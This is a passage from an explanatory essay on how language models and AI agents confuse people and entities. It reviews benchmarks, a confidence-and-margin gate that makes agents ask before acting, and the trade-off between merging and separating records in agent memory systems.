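Those tests used facts the model had just read. A model also has to match names to people and things from its training data. Sakata and colleagues examined this in five older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3 8B, by checking whether mentions of the same entity formed a cluster in the model's internal space. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a cluster contains mentions of other entities (a false merge) or leaves out some mentions of its own (a missed merge).

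The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that several entities share, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with several names. They did worse when an entity's names looked very different. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also played as Taugrés. Sakata and colleagues first reduced each representation to 20 dimensions chosen using the right answers, so their scores measure how much identity information the models contain, not how much of it they use.

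Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether newer models use the information they have. Their Scientist QA test has 2,925 questions, each about two scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a short biography that fits both scientists except for one fact, which rules one of them out. The model has to choose between them without searching the web. One version of the test identifies the scientists only by name, and the other also includes a profile of each.

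| Model | Thinking | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have made them easier for Gemini to answer.

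Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. In 61% of the cases where Claude with low thinking chose the wrong scientist, it had answered both of these questions correctly. That is about 424 errors that ignorance can't explain, compared with about 66 with high thinking. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so they weren't simply choosing the more famous name. Hu and colleagues suspect that a strong association between a person and something like an award or a university overrides the fact that should decide the question.

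For an agent, the last column matters most. A model that answers from memory may attribute one person's history to another, as Google's summary probably did to Ashley MacIsaac. When the same model is given both people's profiles, it almost never confuses them. An agent that looks people up before it acts can therefore avoid most of these errors without a better model, provided it finds the right profiles.

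### Six people over a year

Profiles are harder for an agent to obtain when it has to build them from scattered evidence. *ICM-Bench* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 minutes of artificially generated video, in 839 clips, about a year in the lives of six adults, along with 1,217 questions. Some questions can be answered from one clip, some require several clips connected by the same person, and some are about a lasting trait, such as a habit or family role.

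People answered 93.8% of the questions correctly. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 74.0% overall but only 60.3% on lasting traits, where people scored 89.6%. People could find the answers, so missing evidence in the videos doesn't explain most of the gap. But Gemini answered from written captions of the clips. A caption that says "a man waters the plants" omits the man's face, and the model can't recover it by reasoning over the captions. The floor of 1 − *p* depends on what reaches the model, so poor summaries within the system can raise it.

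Ren and colleagues also tested M3-Agent, a system that links a face to a voice when it infers that they belong to the same person. It answered 45.4% of all questions correctly with these links and 42.9% without them. But on questions about people's lasting traits, it scored slightly lower with the links (24.3%) than without them (27.1%). The difference is only nine questions, but false merges could cause it. A question about someone's habits draws on everything in that person's file, and in one case Ren and colleagues describe, the system had stored observations of different people under one identity.

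General tests can miss such errors completely. On 575 questions from an older video test, M3-Agent scored 52.5% with all its parts and 55.3% after Ren and colleagues removed its face processing. Most of those questions evidently didn't depend on recognising anyone, so a higher score on such a test wouldn't show that a system mixes people up less often.

Models from late 2026 still make false merges. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes software that turns a language model's knowledge into a database, using a model to check whether each new name belongs to an existing entry. In a check of 61 merges, 78% were correct. Typical errors joined related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and Shamash, a particular sun god. A more cautious setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but it missed more true merges, leaving 1,104 entries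 about Babylon instead of 662. The paper also reports that GPT-6-Luna did not resolve whether a mention of Soraya Taheri, a character in *The Kite Runner*, referred to the character in the novel or in the film. The mention may have been ambiguous, in which case leaving the question open was the right response.

### A gate between the request and the action

Suresh Babu and Indukuri, whose request to "email Alex about the launch" appeared at the start, studied models that act, whereas the models so far only had to answer questions. Each of their 60 tasks gave an agent a request, some tools and a set of people, emails, documents, calendar events, customer accounts or tickets. Five models (two versions of Amazon Nova, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task once with each of six methods, for 300 runs per method.

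With the direct method, the agent simply acted. Two others limited its tools, one to those that resembled the request and the other to those needed for the next step. A fourth gave it a list of candidate people or objects. The last two added a check between choosing a tool and using it.

The gate gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request. The agent may act only if the best candidate passes two tests:

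*s*(best) > τ and *s*(best) − *s*(second) > δ.

The confidence test, with threshold τ, stops the agent from acting on a weak match, and the margin test, with threshold δ, stops it from choosing between candidates with similar scores. Suppose τ is 0.8 and δ is 0.2. If Alex Chen scores 0.90 and Alex Kumar 0.85, Chen passes the confidence test but fails the margin test, so the agent asks which one the sender meant. If Kumar scored 0.40 instead, Chen would pass both tests and the agent would email Chen.

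The margin test is needed because scores for how well each person fits don't have to add up to 1, so two people can both fit very well. If the scores were probabilities that added up to 1, a best candidate above 0.8 would leave less than 0.2 for everyone else, and the margin would always exceed 0.6.

In the experiment, the prompts required the models to compare the candidates and act only if one was clearly better supported. The strictest method also required the agent to record its evidence for each choice. The models didn't calculate calibrated scores.

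| Method | Right action | Wrong person or object | Asked or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tools that resemble the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| List of candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

No method chose the wrong tool. Giving the agent a list of candidates didn't help, so its errors didn't come from failing to find the candidates.

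The contrast between 26% and zero is less impressive than it looks, because the first four methods required the agent to choose a target, while the gates let it ask. In five of the 60 tasks, nothing in the request or the records determined the target, and any action was scored as wrong, so an agent that had to act would fail them however capable it was.

Another eight tasks depended on time, such as which of several launch events to reschedule. The direct method failed in all 40 runs of these tasks, often by moving an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch itself. Five different models rarely fail so consistently, so the request may have been less clear than its author thought. Together, these 13 tasks account for 65 of the direct method's 78 errors. The method made no errors with similar documents, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records.

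The gate prevented all 78 errors but deferred far too often, in 205 of its 300 runs. Only 25 of those runs belonged to the five tasks that nobody could have resolved. In the other 180, or 60% of all runs, the records identified the target, and the direct method got at least 127 of those 180 right.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report that the gates never triggered an unnecessary question. They measured this only on tasks with a single plausible candidate, and the published rates imply that there were at most 15 of these. A question about two similar documents doesn't count as unnecessary, even if the documents' dates show which one the user wants.

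Whether the gate is still worth having depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a question. If a question carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong action a penalty of *w*, the direct method's total is 78*w* and the gate's is 205, so the gate is better if *w* is above about 2.6. Emailing a secret to the wrong person is surely worse than that, but opening the wrong document may not be. With the earlier value of 20 for *w*, the direct method's total would be 1,560, compared with 205 for the gate. An agent that asked only in the 25 hopeless runs and got everything else right would have a total of 25, so much of the gate's penalty comes from weak judgement that a better model could improve.

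The gate also fails to enforce some protections. Suppose the director writes "send the launch news to everyone on this list", and the list includes Kumar's private address. The agent knows exactly which address each entry means, so both tests pass. But the agent is unsure whether that address belongs to Kumar, who mustn't receive the news, and the gate doesn't check for this uncertainty.

### Whether stronger models ask

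In the five hopeless tasks, the same models chose a target in every run with the direct method and asked in every run with the gates. So whether they guessed depended more on their instructions than on their ability to notice the ambiguity. If a company tells its assistant to finish every task, the assistant may guess even when it could have asked.

Newer models can detect ambiguity too, if the search results show it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, they held back when a search returned a second match and almost always acted when the search omitted it. The gate would also fail when the search omits a match, because it can't compare the best candidate with one it never receives. A search tool that reports how many records match would help more here than a better model.

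A capable agent might also run another search before acting. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gave nine models 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office programs. In about two thirds of the tasks, the agent had to find the right identifiers itself. When something went wrong, the higher-scoring models more often checked what they needed before continuing, while the lower-scoring ones more often repeated the failed step. This suggests that better agents check more, but it is little evidence of whether they ask more questions, because the test scores only the final state of the software and gives no credit for stopping to ask a sensible question.

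The request to email Alex shows where capability stops helping.

| Situation | Can a better model fix it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier message says which Alex is meant, and the agent misreads it | Yes | Shorter and clearer context |
| The staff directory would settle it, but the agent hasn't looked | Yes, if it learns to look | A rule to look people up first |
| The search tool hides the second Alex | Only if it tries another search | A count of matches |
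| Both Alexes fit everything on record | No, but it can notice and ask | An answer from the sender |
| The sender thought the two were one person | No | A decision by the sender |

The optimists are probably right about the first two rows, and those may cover most of today's errors. But total errors can still rise if a more accurate assistant handles more requests. Suppose an assistant confuses people in 5% of 1,000 requests, and a better model lowers this to 1%, with all the remaining errors caused by evidence the assistant never had. If the company then gives it 10,000 requests, confusions double from 50 to 100. They would also be harder to catch, because nothing the assistant could read would give a reason for doubt.

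## Should an agent's memory merge records or keep them apart?

If an assistant mistakes two people named Alex for one person, the mistake affects only that request unless the assistant stores it in memory, in which case it carries over to every later request. Designers of agent memory therefore have to choose whether the software merges records as it stores them, or keeps similar entries separate and decides who is who each time the agent uses them.

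### Merging at storage

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial memory software that merges records. When a message mentions someone, the software searches its existing entries for similar names and descriptions, and a language model checks whether any of them refers to the same person. If one does, the software combines the entries and updates the name and summary. *H-Mem* matches names by wording and spelling, and also keeps a profile of each important person with both lasting facts and recent news.

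A profile saves the agent from piecing together information about a person from scattered messages. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, *H-Mem* answered 92.0% correctly with profiles and 90.3% without them. The benefit is larger for questions that combine several facts. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextFact* that adding profiles and linking them to the facts raised accuracy on such questions from 77.0% to 84.0%. Replacing the profiles with twenty more separate facts gave the model more text to read, but accuracy was only 81.2%.

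However, these tests can make merging look safer than it is. LoCoMo has ten conversations, and *H-Mem* builds a separate memory for each. Several speakers are called John, but they appear in different conversations, so the software cannot confuse them.

At least one company has stopped changing or deleting the facts its software stores. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the software used to update and delete old facts when new ones arrived, which sometimes erased important information. The new version only adds facts, and a separate index links those about the same person. Its score on the LoCoMo memory benchmark rose from 71.4% to 92.5%, but Mem0 changed its search methods in the same release, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping old facts.

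ContextFact merges entries provisionally after each session, and a language model later reviews them against the original conversations. It may combine more entries or separate some again. The review doesn't change the extracted facts, which are stored separately. Huang and colleagues report that reviewed profiles raised overall accuracy by 1.2 points compared with provisional ones. Profiles rebuilt from the extracted facts did 0.7 to 0.9 points worse than those rebuilt from the conversations. The differences are small, but they suggest that the extracted facts sometimes omit a detail the review needs.

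### Undoing a merge

Suppose on Monday the assistant wrongly merges its entries for Alex Chen, who works in finance, and Alex Kumar, the investor. On Tuesday the director writes "Alex may see the draft accounts", and the assistant attaches this permission to the merged entry. On Wednesday it discovers the mistake and reverses the merge.

| Day | Groups of records | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | {*r*1, *r*2, *r*5}, {*r*3, *r*4} | Chen may approve payments; no launch news to Kumar |
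| Monday | {*r*1, *r*2, *r*3, *r*4, *r*5} | both rules apply to the merged entry |
| Tuesday | {*r*1, *r*2, *r*3, *r*4, *r*5} | as on Monday, and the merged entry may see the draft accounts |
| Wednesday | {*r*1, *r*2, *r*5}, {*r*3, *r*4} | Chen may approve payments; no launch news to Kumar; someone may see the draft accounts |

A backup from Sunday is enough to restore the two groups and the two old rules, but it doesn't help with the draft accounts, because the permission for them didn't exist yet.

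The rest of the table doesn't help either, because the assistant ends Tuesday with the same five records, the same merged group and the same rule whether the director meant Chen or Kumar. No procedure that uses only these can be right in both cases. The cases differ only in the director's message and what surrounded it, so the assistant needs a link from the permission to that message. If the director sent Chen a copy, or went on to mention the audit Chen is working on, the permission is Chen's. Without the link, the software might give the permission to whichever man keeps the merged entry's identifier, and an investor who is selling shares could read unpublished accounts.

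Sometimes the message won't settle the question. If the director picked "Alex" from a contact list that showed only the merged entry, the message may contain only that entry's identifier. The assistant can still use the link to see whom to ask, and it should withhold the accounts from both men until the director replies.

By Wednesday, any message the assistant filed under the merged entry on Tuesday will need sorting again, and some facts may need repair. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as no longer valid. If Kumar mentioned on Tuesday that he had moved to London, Zep could have marked Chen's address in Leeds as out of date, and separating the two men's records wouldn't by itself restore it.

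Rasmussen and colleagues keep every original message and a trail from each fact to the message it came from. They mention the trail as a way to cite sources, but a repair needs it too. The safest repair is to restore Sunday's memory and reprocess every later message with the two men kept apart. Even that can't undo what people did in the meantime, and Kumar may have already read the accounts on Tuesday evening.

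In *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, Beránek (2026) proposes a way to make such repairs rarer. An agent could reason from a guess about identity, but it would need approved evidence before storing a merge. He hasn't built or tested the design.

### Wrong merges and lost facts

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured how merging errors affect what a language model reads from its memory. They studied merges of facts about a person rather than merges of whole people. Each fact has a key made of a person and a property, such as "Alex Chen, time of the daily meeting", and a new fact replaces an older one with the same key. In a missed merge, the software doesn't recognise that a message updates an old fact, so both facts stay in use. In a false merge, it files a message under the wrong key and replaces a fact that is still true.

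They introduced these errors at random into an artificial set of office messages and then made 1,200 queries.

| Errors introduced | Queries that returned an outdated fact | Queries whose current fact was no longer in use | Queries with a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Missed merges, 5% | 10.0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Missed merges, 20% | 37.0% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Missed merges, 40% | 59.2% | 0% | 37.6% |
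| False merges, 5% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 79.5% |
| False merges, 20% | 19.3% | 22.5% | 55.3% |

A result is clean if it includes the current fact but no outdated one and no fact about a namesake. Missed merges and false merges do about equal damage by that measure, but after a missed merge the current fact is still in the result, and the model may use it. When both errors occurred at a rate of 5%, an outdated fact reached the model in 18.3% of requests, but a model with 7 billion parameters repeated one in only 4.2%. After a false merge, the current fact is missing from the result, and nothing indicates that it is missing.

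Merging nothing also causes errors. When Deng and Sinchaisri switched off replacement altogether, 70.3% of queries returned an outdated fact, and the share of correct completions by the same model fell from 92.9% to 70.4%. In a different setup without replacement, telling the model to prefer the latest date raised its score only from 62.9% to 65.4%. Choosing between old and new facts at the time of use was too hard for that model, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026.

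Language models also made errors when assigning the keys. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters found at least 98% of the right keys in reworded messages, compared with 81% for a simple rule that looked for known words. But only 56 to 64% of queries gave a clean result with the models' keys, compared with 78% with the rule's. The rule often assigned no key but never assigned a wrong one. The models sometimes assigned the wrong property, for instance by filing a change of room as a change of meeting time, but never the wrong person.

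These false merges can't fully explain the models' worse results, although Deng and Sinchaisri attribute the results to them. The most accurate model misfiled only 13 of 1,268 messages. Each misfiled message can displace at most two current facts, and no fact was the answer to more than two queries. These errors could therefore affect at most 52 of the 720 queries, but the current fact was missing in about 198.

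The task got much harder when the models had to invent the keys themselves. A user's circumstances changed in 32 cases from simulated chats, and the best methods connected the new fact to the old one in only two of them. Showing one model the existing keys helped it make those two connections, but it also raised the share of keys that joined unrelated topics from 4% to 29%.

Separately, some queries returned a fact about the wrong person with the same first name. The namesakes had different surnames in the artificial messages, so the memory held an entry for each. A rule that favoured the recipient of the user's message, and people connected with the recipient, reduced the share of queries with this error from 12.1% to 3.2%. A stricter rule that allowed only facts about the recipient eliminated the error, but with it the memory retrieved only 2% of the facts that users needed about anyone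 else.

Neither rule solved the problem when Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten LoCoMo conversations into one memory. For questions about speakers who shared a first name, 54.3% of the results included a fact from a namesake's conversation. With the stricter rule, 30.1% still did. The first rule couldn't work at all, because a memory that identifies people by name alone merges namesakes before any matching begins. The software stored every John as "john", so there were no separate entries to choose between.

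### Deciding at each use

Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, designed a memory that keeps similar entities apart. Its software adds every observation to a permanent log and builds entries for people and companies from it. Two entries with similar names get a link but never merge. The software scores each pair of names as

0.6 × (overlap in wording) + 0.4 × (similarity in meaning),

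and links the pair if the score is above a set threshold. The invented companies Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems share two of their four different words, an overlap of 0.5. If their similarity in meaning were 0.9, the score would be 0.66.

DISCERN determines which facts replace which when it stores them, and leaves open only which entity a question is about. For example, when a company's revenue changes, the software marks the old figure as out of date but keeps it.

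To answer a question, a language model searches the memory for up to eight rounds. It must finish with one of four responses.

| What the search leaves | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more entities that fit | Clarify | "What is Zephyron's revenue?" could mean either company |
| One entity, with a value that hasn't changed | Answer | Zephyron Cloud Systems has a revenue of $18 million |
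| One entity, with a value that has changed | Update | Zephyron Cloud Solutions now has $5.1 billion, up from $4.8 billion |
| No entity that fits, or no current value | Abstain | Nobody has mentioned how many people Zephyron Cloud Systems employs |

Ahuja and colleagues compared DISCERN with eight alternatives on 310 questions about invented sales meetings. The table compares DISCERN with four of those alternatives on two of the skills tested.

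| System | Noticing that a question is ambiguous (15 questions) | Leaving out a similar entity's facts (71 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Extracted facts and summaries | 40.0% | 87.3% |
| Agent that searches repeatedly | 33.3% | 90.1% |
| HippoRAG2, a graph of linked facts | 33.3% | 80.3% |
| Single search by meaning | 13.3% | 83.1% |

None of DISCERN's rivals scored above 40% on the ambiguous questions. DISCERN was also the best at detecting when its memory didn't contain an answer, with an F1 score of 0.924 compared with 0.802 for the next best.

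The first column is very weak evidence because it covers only 15 questions. A score of 80% means 12 right answers, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 93%. The right response to all 15 was to ask which entity the user meant, which is one of the four responses DISCERN was built to give. On the larger set of 71 questions, three other systems were better than DISCERN at keeping similar entities' facts apart, even though its storage design should help most with that skill.

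It is also doubtful that the storage design produced the high score. Four of the rivals keep every passage and merge nothing, yet they scored between 13% and 40% on the ambiguous questions. In a separate set of trials, DISCERN got 93% of these questions right with eight rounds of searching, 60% with four and 20% with one. Removing the tool that looks up similar names left the score at 93%. Repeated searching seems to matter more than the links do. None of the tests runs the same search on a memory that merges its entries, so they don't measure how much keeping entries apart contributes.

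Waiting until the moment of use to decide whether to merge records lets the agent take account of evidence that arrived after the records did. However, it can also delay the agent's response. DISCERN took 7.6 seconds on average to find an answer. That is acceptable for an email, but it would have been too slow for the car in Tempe, which hit the pedestrian 5.6 seconds after first detecting her.

The person who could clear up an ambiguity may also be unavailable by the time the agent needs the answer. When the director wrote "Alex may see the draft accounts", the director could have answered a question about it in a few seconds. If the assistant waits until Kumar asks for the accounts, the director may be on holiday. So even an agent that leaves ordinary facts unresolved should ask about an ambiguous rule as soon as someone gives it.

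### Whether extra entries are the safe mistake

A memory that never merges records will sometimes have two entries for one person. Ahuja and colleagues call this the safe way to fail. An agent can inspect an extra entry and discard it, but a false merge can attach one company's revenue to another and permanently lose the distinction between them. *MELD* (2026), a method for combining the memories of several agents, also treats the false merge as the dangerous error, although it merges facts rather than records of people.

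The argument works for recall. Suppose the assistant has two linked entries for Kumar, one from the shareholder register and one from his letter. If the director asks what Kumar has said about his shares, the assistant can follow the link and read both.

Keeping records separate but linked doesn't work for a protection unless the assistant also follows the link when it checks for rules. If it looks up only the private address in the letter, it finds an entry with no rules and sends Kumar the launch news, as it would after any other split.

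To fix this, the assistant should look up permissions and protections differently. For a permission, it should read only *T*(*P*(*r*)), the rules of the group that contains the record. For a protection, it should also read *T*(*H*) for every group *H* linked to that group, and not act if any of these rules forbids the action. It should follow only one link, since a long enough chain of similar names could connect almost anyone to Kumar.

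DISCERN's procedure isn't suited to finding protections recorded under similar names. It requires the agent to check for similar names only when a question is vague. If the question gives an entity's full name, the agent may skip the check, and its instructions warn against bringing in facts about similarly named entities. That makes sense for a question about a company's revenue. But an order to email "A. R. Kumar" also gives a full name, and the assistant needs to know that a similar entry carries a protection.

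The links can also miss the entries that matter most. If two names have no wording in common, the first part of DISCERN's score is zero and the total can't exceed 0.4, however close the names are in meaning. With a threshold above 0.4, DISCERN would never link an entry called "sailor71", the name in Kumar's private address, to "Alex Kumar". A protection needs links based on all the evidence, such as a shared telephone number or a signature, and a threshold low enough to include people who are probably not Kumar.

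Linking records this loosely also extends the protection to strangers. If 30 of the company's contacts were linked to Kumar, all 30 would miss the launch news. The company may accept that for a few weeks, but using the same lookup to enforce a travel ban would be cruel, because it would stop everyone whose name resembled that of the person on the list.

*H-Mem* merges records, but it could use the same lookup. When it leaves two short or nickname-like names as separate entries, it may add an "overlap" link, which helps a search reach both without treating them as one person. Protections therefore depend less on whether the software merges records or keeps them apart than on whether it follows such links before it acts.

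Requests to delete someone's data have the same problem. If Cara asks the assistant to forget her and it has two entries for her, it may delete one and keep the other. Merging the entries correctly would help, but not enough. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that removing a fact from search doesn't erase it, and that their own software can't fully delete anything. In a design like DISCERN's, the software can rebuild every entry from its permanent log, so Cara's details could reappear after a rebuild unless someone removes them from the log too.
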